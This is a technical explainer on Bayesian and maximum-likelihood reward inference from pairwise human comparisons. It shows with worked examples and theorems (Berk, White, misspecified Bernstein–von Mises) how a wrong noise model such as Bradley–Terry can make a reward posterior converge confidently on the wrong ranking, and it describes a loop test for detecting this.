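# Confidently wrong reward posteriors under misspecified human noise models

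## How a reward is inferred from noisy human choices

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers. A programmer can write this rule in one line for a board game, but it is very hard to write one that covers everything people care about in driving, housework or conversation. Researchers therefore try to recover the reward function from human behaviour. When the behaviour is a person performing the task, this is called inverse reinforcement learning.

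Such a performance is called a demonstration. The other common kind of evidence is the pairwise comparison, in which a person picks the better of two options, such as two chatbot replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences, uses comparisons. Engineers train a reward model so that the differences between its scores predict people's picks, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. The set has two members for a comparison, but for a demonstration it contains every course of action the person could have taken, and nobody shows the person that list. Even switching a robot off counts as such a choice, since the person could have let it run.

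People do not always pick the option they value most, because they misread, get tired and overlook things. A machine that learns from their choices therefore needs a noise model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each choice for any given reward.

### A probability distribution over rewards

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed the Bayesian version of the method, which computes a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. They argued that behaviour usually carries too little information to identify one reward. In one small example, the expert keeps taking an action that can lead to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of them would explain this behaviour.

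Their calculation starts from a prior, the probability of each reward before any choice comes in. With no information at all, the prior can be uniform. For a problem in which most states hardly matter, they suggested a prior that puts most rewards near zero. The second ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if a given reward were the true one, and the noise model supplies it. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

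posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × likelihood(choices, given R)

The result is the reward posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after updating on the human choices.

To get a likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a rule that does not change over time. The fixed rule let them treat the choices as independent given the reward and multiply their probabilities together. They assumed that the probability of each choice rises exponentially with the action's long-run value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward from acting optimally afterwards.

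They also showed that a machine acting on the posterior minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward. If the posterior concentrates on the wrong rewards, the machine will therefore optimise the wrong average.

### The Boltzmann model and β

The exponential rule has a name from physics. In the Boltzmann choice model, the probability of picking option x from a set is

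P(x) = exp(β·r(x)) / Σ exp(β·r(y)), with the sum running over all options y in the set.

Here r(x) is the value of x, and β is the rationality coefficient (Ramachandran and Amir wrote α). With only two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))).

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

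A higher β makes the modelled person more likely to pick the better option. If A is worth 1 more than B, the person picks A 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the chance of error falls to zero. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so a gap of 2 at β = 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 at β = 2. Researchers have often not measured β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work tended either to leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to fix one convenient value for every kind of feedback.

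The model has decent arguments for it besides convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes least (the one with maximum entropy) about a person whose choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Hamilton and colleagues collect many other derivations, including one that gets the two-option form by requiring odds to multiply along a chain. Someone who prefers A to B at 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, must then prefer A to C at 6 to 1. This is a strong requirement, and whether real people meet it is an empirical question.

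### One update by hand

For example, a kitchen robot learning its owner's taste in drinks might consider only two candidate rewards. In the first, tea is worth 1 more than coffee, and in the second, the two drinks are worth the same. The robot starts by giving the two rewards equal probability and uses a Boltzmann model of the owner's choices with β = 1.

The owner picks tea. That choice had probability 0.731 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.731/0.5, or 1.46. A second choice of tea multiplies them by 1.46 again, to 2.14 to 1. Then the owner picks coffee, which had probability 0.269 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second. This multiplies the odds by 0.54, lowering them to 1.15 to 1.

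The prior sets the starting odds, and each choice multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, so the order of the choices makes no difference. Because the ratios multiply, a mild imbalance in the choices soon leads to near-certainty. If the owner picks tea 73 times out of 100, the odds for the first candidate reach about 59,000 to 1.

The size of each ratio comes from the noise model, though, not from the owner. If the robot had assumed β = 5 instead of β = 1, a single choice of coffee would have divided the odds for the first candidate by about 75 instead of by less than 2.

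### Ways for the noise model to be wrong

When the noise model is right, the reward posterior can be trustworthy. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Boltzmann likelihood and independence assumption as the 2007 paper. In tests on 100 random grid worlds, with simulated experts who chose by the Boltzmann rule, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of the states, as they should.

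Real people, unlike simulated Boltzmann experts, do not choose exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts. A noise model is misspecified if it cannot reproduce the true choice probabilities with the true reward, and often it cannot reproduce them with any reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some misspecification will always remain, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. They think the useful question is how much error in the inferred reward results from a given error in the model.

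The harm from a misspecified noise model depends on exactly what is wrong with it, and is not always large. One of Ramachandran and Amir's simulated experts looked ahead slightly fewer steps than the task's full horizon, a small systematic fault that their likelihood did not describe. Their method still recovered rewards better than the earlier algorithm they compared it with.

A β that is too high or too low misstates the noise level, but this is not always harmful. If β is off by the same factor for every choice and the candidate rewards can take any scale, the fitted reward stretches or shrinks to compensate. In Xing's version of this result, the reward inferred from a rater who gives equally limited attention to every comparison is the true reward multiplied by a constant, with the ranking intact. A wrong β can cause problems when the reward cannot rescale, as with the robot's two fixed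 candidates, or when a single β is used for both careful answers and clumsy demonstrations.

The form of the noise can be wrong too. In the mildest case, the curve is only slightly different. For example, the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses a normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses a logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits. But in simulations from *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), when the noise was normal, or logistic with a different scale, a Bradley–Terry fit missed one item's merit by more than 0.16 on average, while a method that assumed no particular curve was almost unbiased. Some of that error probably comes only from the difference in scale, since standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 and standard normal noise has one of 1.

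The form of the noise model is more seriously wrong when people's attention varies from pair to pair. People may split 50–50 over two replies because the replies are equally good, or because one has a flaw that few readers catch. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and a Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. When attention varies, the odds of choosing A over C generally no longer equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, and then no assignment of scores fits. Xing found larger departures from this rule than chance would explain in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies.

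A poor fit to the data can show that a noise model has the wrong form, but some errors of form don't worsen the fit. Suppose raters consistently favour familiar formats, so that each reply gets a fixed bonus for its format. Bradley–Terry scores can then match every choice probability exactly while including the bonus in the reward, which makes the inferred reward wrong.

Finally, the independence assumption can fail. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if, given the reward, one choice carries no information about the next. Raters who copy their own earlier answers or share a misconception violate this condition, even if the model describes each single choice perfectly.

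### Measuring how wrong a model is

Statisticians measure the gap between a model and the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with the model instead of the true distribution. For a coin that truly lands heads with probability p, and a model that puts the probability at q, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula

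kl(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that puts heads at 50% has a KL divergence from the truth of 0.082 nats per toss. A model that puts heads at 90% is also off by 20 points, but its divergence is 0.154 because it gives tails a probability of only 10% when they occur 30% of the time. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the coin's.

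*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains the divergence in terms of the average likelihood of each observation over a very long run of data, which connects it directly to Bayesian updating. If a learner considers only the two wrong coins, at 50% and 90%, and starts with even odds, then after 100 tosses with 70 heads it favors the fair coin by about 1,260 to 1. The coin being tossed is not fair, but Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates with one another, and the 90% coin fits the data worse.

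The true distribution describes how people actually choose, and each candidate reward, combined with the noise model, predicts a distribution over those choices. The KL-closest reward is the one whose predicted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on this reward as data accumulates.

### When several rewards predict the same choices

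Misspecification is easy to confuse with non-identifiability, which arises when several rewards predict exactly the same choices. For example, adding 10 to the values of both tea and coffee leaves the difference between them unchanged, so we can't distinguish the new reward from the old one by observing choices between the two drinks. The likelihood ratio is always exactly 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. For the Bradley–Terry model, Xing shows that once the comparisons link all the options, the scores, where they exist, are unique up to an added constant.

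Non-identifiability occurs even with a perfect noise model, so Skalse and Abate analyse it separately. The posterior stays spread over the equivalent rewards however many choices are observed. This ambiguity is often tolerable. For the standard noise models, Skalse and Abate find that it does no harm as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but they cannot guarantee this for a new environment. By contrast, a posterior built on a misspecified model can be narrow and wrong, and the user cannot detect the error from its width.

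An engineer who distrusts the Boltzmann model can allow attention and bias to vary freely from pair to pair. But Xing proves that, with enough of that freedom, any reward can explain the same comparisons. The likelihood is then flat across rewards, and more comparisons of the same sort do not help. Making the noise model more flexible therefore cannot by itself cure misspecification, because the engineer has to keep some restriction to infer the reward, and that restriction may be false.

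Even unlimited data may not correct a false restriction in a model. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by their performance, gives an example that involves no human choices. Two policies score either 1 or 0, the first scoring 1 with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. A third always scores 0.85, the best average of the three. Yet the second policy beats the third about 70% of the time, because it wins whenever it scores 1 and the comparison ignores how much it loses by when it scores 0. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the wins and losses ranks the second policy first, and more trials only make the fit more confident in that order. When the data are human choices instead of scores, the same question is what happens to the reward posterior as data grows if the noise model is wrong.

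## Three answers ranked in the wrong order by an attentive-looking model

A reward posterior can converge on the wrong ranking even when most judges prefer the better answer in every pair. Xing shows this with three answers to one question, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The true reward is how much a judge would value an answer after considering everything relevant. Judges often don't consider everything, so Xing multiplies each true difference in reward by an attention multiplier that can vary from pair to pair, which in effect gives each pair its own β.

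For instance, B and C might share a layout, so that C's mistake stands out when the two are side by side, while A takes a different approach that is harder to compare with either. The example works at a range of scales. At one that Xing checked, the numbers are:

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Log odds for the better answer | Judges who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
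| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, so ranking the answers by majority vote gives the correct order. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same votes puts B first.

### Solving for the scores

Only differences between scores matter in a Bradley–Terry model, so let C's score be 0 and call the scores of A and B x and y. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the probability that the model gives to an option whose score is higher by t. If judges compare each pair equally often, setting the derivatives of the average log-likelihood to zero gives two equations:

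σ(x − y) + σ(x) = 0.5987 + 0.5987 = 1.1974

σ(y − x) + σ(y) = 0.4013 + 0.8808 = 1.2821

The left side of the first equation is the number of wins the model predicts for A in one round of three comparisons, and the right side is the number A gets on average. The second equation does the same for B. The fit therefore matches each answer's total wins, but it can mispredict the win rate in every pair. B beats C so often that it has more total wins than A, so the fit gives B the higher score.

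The solution is x = 0.984 and y = 1.107. Substituting these values gives 0.4694 + 0.7280 = 1.1974 for A and 0.5306 + 0.7515 = 1.2821 for B, as required. Xing also derives a shortcut for log odds close to zero, which gives 1.07 and 1.33 here. The shortcut overstates B's lead but ranks A and B in the same order.

The fitted model gives A a 46.9% chance of beating B, but the true figure is 59.9%. It gives A a 72.8% chance against C (the true figure is 59.9%) and B a 75.2% chance against C (the true figure is 88.1%). Each prediction is off by the same 12.9 points because the fit must preserve each answer's total wins. It underestimates A's wins against B, so it must overestimate A's wins against C and underestimate B's wins against C. A system that chose answers by these scores would show people B, which is worth half as much as A.

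### Why more data leads there

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to a posterior when the model is wrong. The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose a machine is weighing two candidate rewards, R1 and R2. After n choices,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum over all n choices of ln[ P(choice given R1) / P(choice given R2) ].

Divide both sides by n. The prior term shrinks towards zero, since it stays fixed while n grows. If the choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the law of large numbers takes the rest to the average value of the log ratio under the real choice probabilities. Adding and subtracting the log of the real probability inside that average splits it into two KL divergences:

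log posterior odds / n → KL(real choices ‖ R2) − KL(real choices ‖ R1).

The log odds therefore grow linearly, at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences, so the odds grow exponentially. The posterior comes to favor the true reward only if that reward's predictions are the closest to the human's actual behavior.

In the three-answer example, the fitted scores have a divergence of 0.0416 nats per comparison, averaged over the three pairs. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, give 0.1214. The formula assumes β = 1 and these judges are mostly noisier than that, so a fairer comparison shrinks the true rewards to the best-fitting scale (0.95, 0.48 and 0). This lowers their divergence to 0.0701, which is still worse than that of the fitted scores. Each comparison therefore adds 0.0285 on average to the log odds in favour of the wrong scores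 over the rescaled true rewards. After 500 comparisons, the expected log odds correspond to about 1.5 million to 1 in favour of the wrong scores.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the conditions for the full theorem when the list of candidates is finite: every candidate has a finite divergence from the truth, exactly one has the smallest divergence, and the prior gives each a positive probability. The last condition matters because Bayesian updating only multiplies prior probabilities, so a reward that starts with zero probability stays at zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes an extreme case in which an agent is certain from the start that a quantity is zero and so never learns otherwise.

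With a continuum of candidates, the prior must put some probability near the best one. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence, even when the candidates are entire functions. The rate depends on how rich the set of candidates is and how much prior probability lies near the best ones.

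The example meets the uniqueness condition. Xing proves that there is a single best set of scores, up to an added constant, whenever the comparisons link all the answers and no choice is certain. (If C never won, its best score would be minus infinity.) Uniqueness can fail in other models. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point and found that exponential models meet them under mild assumptions. Bradley–Terry models with a fixed list of options are exponential models.

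When several parameter values tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior concentrates on those that require the fewest exact conditions on the parameters, according to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026). Suppose there are two parameters, and a whole line of values fits as well as an isolated point elsewhere. After t observations, the region that still fits near the line is a strip with width of order 1/√t, while the region near the point is a disc with area of order 1/t. The odds in favour of the line therefore grow like √t, much more slowly than the exponential growth in odds between rewards with different divergences.

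### The same limit without a posterior

Engineers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which gives one best set of scores and no posterior. The econometrician Halbert White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that this estimate still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong, and that the limit is again the point with the smallest KL divergence. White credited Berk and the statistician Peter Huber with first asking, independently of each other, what happens when the model is wrong. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), trace the idea through Huber's 1967 proof of convergence and Hirotugu Akaike's 1972 observation that Huber's limit minimises the KL divergence.

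The conditions are similar to the Bayesian ones, except that there is no prior and so no condition on its support. Fortunati and colleagues require the KL divergence to have a unique minimum in the interior of the parameter space, and the log-likelihood to curve in every direction there. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the result informally from the same law of large numbers. The average log-likelihood of a parameter approaches a constant minus its KL divergence, so maximising one minimises the other. With enough data, an engineer who trains a reward model in the ordinary way and one who computes a full posterior will both put B above A.

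The usefulness of this limit depends on what the engineer wants. White warned that it may not equal the quantity of interest. In a later review, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, Bochkina (2022) notes that work on misspecification usually assumes that the closest parameter is the one the researcher cares about. That assumption is often reasonable for prediction, and the KL-closest reward does predict these judges as well as a single set of scores can. But the engineer wanted to know what the answers are worth, and the KL-closest reward ranks the top two in the wrong order.

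### How fast the wrong order becomes certain

With plenty of data and a smooth prior, the posterior for A's lead over B is approximately normal. Its centre approaches 0.9843 − 1.1068 = −0.1225. Its variance depends on the information in each comparison, which in a Bradley–Terry model is p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability. This is 0.249 for A and B, 0.198 for A and C, and 0.187 for B and C.

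Comparisons with C also bear on A's lead over B, but only through a chain of two links. The direct and indirect information combine as electrical conductances do:

0.249 + (0.198 × 0.187)/(0.198 + 0.187) = 0.345.

With n comparisons split equally, each pair gets n/3 of them, and the variance is 3/(0.345·n), or about 8.7/n. The normal curve then gives the posterior probability that A is better than B:

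| Comparisons | Standard deviation of A's lead | Probability that A is better than B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.132 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| 20,000 | 0.021 | 2 in a billion |

These figures hold the centre at its limiting value. In a real sample the centre would vary, so at 500 comparisons some datasets would still put A ahead. By 20,000 comparisons the limiting value is almost six standard deviations from zero, so a dataset is very unlikely to put A ahead.

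The order takes thousands of comparisons to settle, even though 500 were enough to make the true proportions look very improbable, because the posterior can get quite close to the best fit without putting B ahead. If A and B both score 1.04, the divergence is 0.0425 nats, only 0.0009 more than the minimum. A difference that small has to add up over many comparisons before it affects the posterior much.

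The wrong posterior is about as wide as a correct one would be. If judges had paid equal attention to every pair, with a multiplier of 0.4 throughout, the Bradley–Terry model would have been right up to scale. After 500 comparisons, its posterior would have centred on a lead of 0.40 for A, with a standard deviation of 0.130. The wrong posterior has one of 0.132. (Even when the centre is right, a posterior's width can be wrong for reasons of its own, such as one judge's answers counting several times over.)

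### The limit depends on which pairs people compare

So far each pair has come up equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what happens in general. They first group the records by pair, ignoring who won. Within one pair, the average training loss is the cross-entropy between the real choice probability and the predicted one. This splits into the entropy of the real choices, which no reward can change, and the KL divergence from the real choices to the prediction. Adding up the pairs, they find that Bradley–Terry training minimises

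the sum over pairs of (share of comparisons spent on the pair) × KL(real choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability).

If some reward reproduces every choice probability, it makes all these terms zero, and the shares have no effect on the limit. Otherwise, the shares determine how well the model fits each pair. Xing reaches a similar result for log odds near zero, where the fit approximates a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds.

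Changing the shares in the three-answer example moves the limit a long way, although the judges and their choice probabilities stay the same:

| Share on A–B | Share on A–C | Share on B–C | Limit for A | Limit for B | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.98 | 1.11 | B |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.09 | 1.00 | A |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.68 | 1.49 | B |
| 50% | none | 50% | 2.40 | 2.00 | A |
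| none | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 2.00 | B |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.40 | 0.00 | A |

A ranks first when more than about 42% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. An engineer who didn't know the true rewards would have no reason to prefer a share on either side of that threshold.

Each of the last three rows leaves out one pair, which lets the model fit the other two perfectly. The row without A–B matches a common design in which judges compare every candidate with the same reference answer. There, the model scores B 1.6 above A, even though a direct vote would favour A. In the row without B–C, the model gives B and C the same score, although 88% of judges prefer B.

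The shares can also change during learning, since many systems choose their next question based on what they have learned so far. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions affect the data they get. The KL-closest set then depends on the mix of actions, and if that mix settles, the posterior concentrates on the set for the final mix. In the example, a system that mostly asked about the pair with the closest scores would keep asking about A and B until their share passed 42%, and would then rank A first. It would be right only because the pair it mostly asked about happened to be the badly fitted one.

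Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data. They used 16 random items as both prompts and responses, defined the true scores with a small neural network, and generated comparisons that a Bradley–Terry model could represent exactly. For a second version, they added up to 20 loops per prompt. In each loop, one response gains votes against a second, the second against a third, and the third against the first. No set of scores can represent such loops. The team trained a network on each version and averaged the results over five runs.

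| Version | Comparisons | Error in the scores | Error in the choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry data | 128 | 0.242 | 6.9 points |
| Bradley–Terry data | 131,072 | 0.098 | 2.8 points |
| Data with loops | 128 | 0.253 | 10.2 points |
| Data with loops | 131,072 | 0.073 | 6.6 points |

As the theorem predicts, the scores approached the same target in both versions, while the probabilities stayed much further off when the data contained loops. But the experiment could not have produced a wrong ranking, because Pukdee and colleagues built the loops so that each response's extra wins exactly balanced its extra losses, which left the KL-closest scores unchanged. Uneven attention need not preserve this balance, and in the three-answer example it changes the total wins and therefore the ranking.

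Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82.2% right, and the others got between 74.0% and 78.4%. They attribute part of the gap to training comparisons that covered too few of the distinctions in the test. This fits the view that the choice of pairs matters, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the test labels came from another reward model.

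### The cycle test

An engineer can check for this kind of misspecification without knowing the true rewards by adding up the log odds of each answer over the next around the loop. Here they are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C, and −0.4 for C over A, which total 2.0. If the log odds were differences between scores, the total would be zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once.

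Xing proves that some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared answers. The harder direction is showing that such scores exist when every loop sums to zero. One can choose a reference answer and score every other answer by summing the log odds along any path to the reference. Every path gives the same score because the loops sum to zero, so the differences between scores match the log odds for every compared pair.

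In the example, the test would detect the misspecification early. With 500 comparisons split equally, the standard error of the loop total is about 0.33, so a total of 2.0 is about six standard errors from zero. At that point the posterior still gives A an 18% chance of being better than B. The data therefore contain strong evidence against the model long before the posterior concentrates on the wrong order. Bayesian updating doesn't use this evidence, so someone has to run the test separately. The general idea dates back at least to 1982, when White proposed tests for misspecification.

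Xing ran the test on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and keeping the largest connected group, Xing had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. These pairs form a network with 43 independent loops.

Chance makes loop totals differ from zero in a finite sample. To allow for this, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes of the same size, and measured how much of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no scores could account for it. The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes, while in the artificial sets it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty. The p-value was 0.008, and a likelihood-ratio test gave a similar value of 0.007.

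The result remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, but counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where replies are presumably hardest to judge, and absent for mathematical ones, but there was too little data on each subject to establish a difference between them.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of the loops. The votes come from many people and prompts, and combining votes from groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model perfectly can also produce loops. Xing points this out and claims only that no single set of scores fits the pooled votes. The study also covers only the pairs that the website showed.

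The misfit in the Chatbot Arena votes was also small. The best-fitting scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The three-answer example is much more extreme. It loses 0.060 bits, and about 31% of the variation in its log odds is cyclic. The votes give no direct evidence that any real model is ranked in the wrong place, but a small misfit doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, since the reference-answer design gives the wrong order with no misfit.

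Xing also gives a rule of thumb for the loss that loops cause. When log odds are near zero, the best possible scores lose about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part, in nats. For the Chatbot Arena votes, this came to 0.0038 bits, close to the measured loss. For the three-answer example, it gives 0.056 nats instead of the exact 0.042, because log odds of 2.0 are too large for the approximation.

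The way a dataset was made can sometimes show in advance that Bradley–Terry scores may not fit it. Pukdee and colleagues show that the scores fit exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are drawn independently of each other. They treat datasets as suspect when someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then not independent.

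### Why comparisons alone cannot separate reward from attention

Letting attention and bias vary freely from pair to pair does not repair the noise model, because any reward can then explain the same votes. Each pair supplies one number, its log odds, while the model has several unknowns to explain it:

log odds = default + attention × difference in reward.

The default is any pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with its reward, such as the pull of its position on the screen. Xing's proof that the unknowns can't be separated starts with any rewards and any attention multipliers. It then sets the default for each pair to the observed log odds minus attention × reward difference, so the model reproduces the data exactly.

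For example, suppose someone claims that the true rewards are in the opposite order, with A worth 0, B worth 1 and C worth 2, and that attention is always 1. Defaults of 1.4 for A over B, 2.4 for A over C and 3.0 for B over C would then explain every vote, even if those defaults are implausible.

If defaults are ruled out, attention can weaken a preference but not reverse it, because attention can't be negative. Every majority must then favour the better answer, so the votes are enough to establish that A is better than B and B is better than C, even though the Bradley–Terry fit gets the order wrong. The sizes of the differences remain unknown. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0, with multipliers of 0.044, 0.04 and 2.0, fit the votes as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 do. A system would need those sizes to weigh a large gain for one person against small losses for others.

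Low attention also makes votes less informative. Suppose an engineer knows the attention multiplier and the size of the difference between two answers, and only needs to find out which answer is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 21 votes for A and C but at least 2 for B and C, even though the true difference between A and C is twice that between B and C.

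Separating reward from attention takes either an assumption or another kind of measurement. Xing looked at response times in an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. The steepness of the choice curve, which plays the role of β, varied sixfold between people. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

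That is still not much information per choice, and judging the angle of a bar is simpler than judging a chatbot's answer. A slow response may also mean different things. A judge might hesitate between two equally good answers, but a judge who misses a hidden flaw may well choose the wrong answer quickly.

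## Repeated labels counted as independent evidence

With three unevenly judged answers, the reward posterior had the wrong centre but about the right width. Duplicated records can produce the opposite fault, a posterior with roughly the right centre but the wrong width. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and a faulty export script writes each verdict to the file ten times. An engineer then fits a Bradley–Terry model that treats the 1,000 rows as independent choices.

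If 73 of the 100 annotators prefer the first answer, 730 of the 1,000 rows record that preference. The share is still 73%, so the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27) = 0.99, the same as the engineer would get from a file without the repeated labels. But with a flat prior, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 1.13, while 100 independent answers justify only an interval from 0.55 to 1.44.

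The copies do this by raising the likelihood to the tenth power. For the kitchen robot with its two candidate rewards, one choice of tea multiplied the odds by 1.46. Ten copies of that choice in the robot's log would multiply the odds by 45, even though the owner chose tea only once.

### What the width of a posterior should be

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would catch the true value in 95% of repeated datasets, and the share it really catches is its coverage. Nothing in the definitions makes these two intervals agree. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that they do agree in large samples, if the model is right and reasonably smooth:

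posterior of θ ≈ Normal(θ̂, I⁻¹/n)

θ̂ across repeated datasets ≈ Normal(true θ, I⁻¹/n)

Here θ is the list of unknown rewards, θ̂ is its maximum-likelihood estimate, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak. The variance is the same in both lines, so the posterior is as wide as the sampling distribution of the estimate. The prior does not affect this limit as long as its density is continuous and positive near the true value. Laplace had a result of this type in 1820, Bernstein and von Mises proved later versions, and Lucien Le Cam named the theorem in 1953.

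Berk's theorem tells us where a misspecified posterior ends up, but not its shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, found the shape. The posterior is still approximately normal, but its variance and the variance of the estimate no longer need to match:

posterior of θ ≈ Normal(θ̂, D⁻¹/n)

θ̂ across repeated datasets ≈ Normal(θ*, D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n)

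The KL-closest parameter is θ*. D is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, so it measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameter moves away. V is the variance of the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the push that one observation gives to the estimate. (These letters follow Bochkina. Kleijn and van der Vaart write V for the curvature.)

The two variances differ because only one depends on the real scatter in the data. Near its peak, the log posterior is a parabola with curvature nD, so the posterior has variance D⁻¹/n regardless of that scatter. The estimate differs from θ* by roughly D⁻¹ times the average gradient. That average has variance V/n, which gives the estimate a variance of roughly D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance because V sits between two copies of D⁻¹. When the model is right, V equals D and the sandwich reduces to D⁻¹/n. When the model is wrong,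 Bochkina notes, the sandwich is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimator of θ* can have if the true model is unknown. A posterior narrower than that implies more precision than any such estimator could achieve.

Like the convergence of maximum likelihood, the theorem requires independent observations and a single KL-closest parameter θ* inside the allowed range, where the KL divergence has curvature in every direction. The log-likelihood must not change too abruptly near θ*, V must be invertible, and the prior must have a continuous, positive density near θ*. A statistical test must also be able to distinguish θ* from distant parameters as the data grows. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that such tests exist when the parameters fill a closed, bounded set and the model varies continuously with them.

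### D and V for pairwise comparisons

In a Bradley–Terry model, one comparison between options i and j contributes the gradient (y − p)z. Here y is 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses, p is the fitted probability that i wins, and z is a list with +1 for option i, −1 for option j and 0 elsewhere. If q is the real probability that i wins, then

D = average over comparisons of p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

V = average over comparisons of [q(1 − q) + (q − p)²]·zzᵀ.

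One option's score is fixed at zero. The gradient is never larger than the list z, so the log-likelihood never changes abruptly, and D has curvature in every direction if the comparisons link all the options. The observed choices affect D only through the fitted probabilities, and their scatter appears in V.

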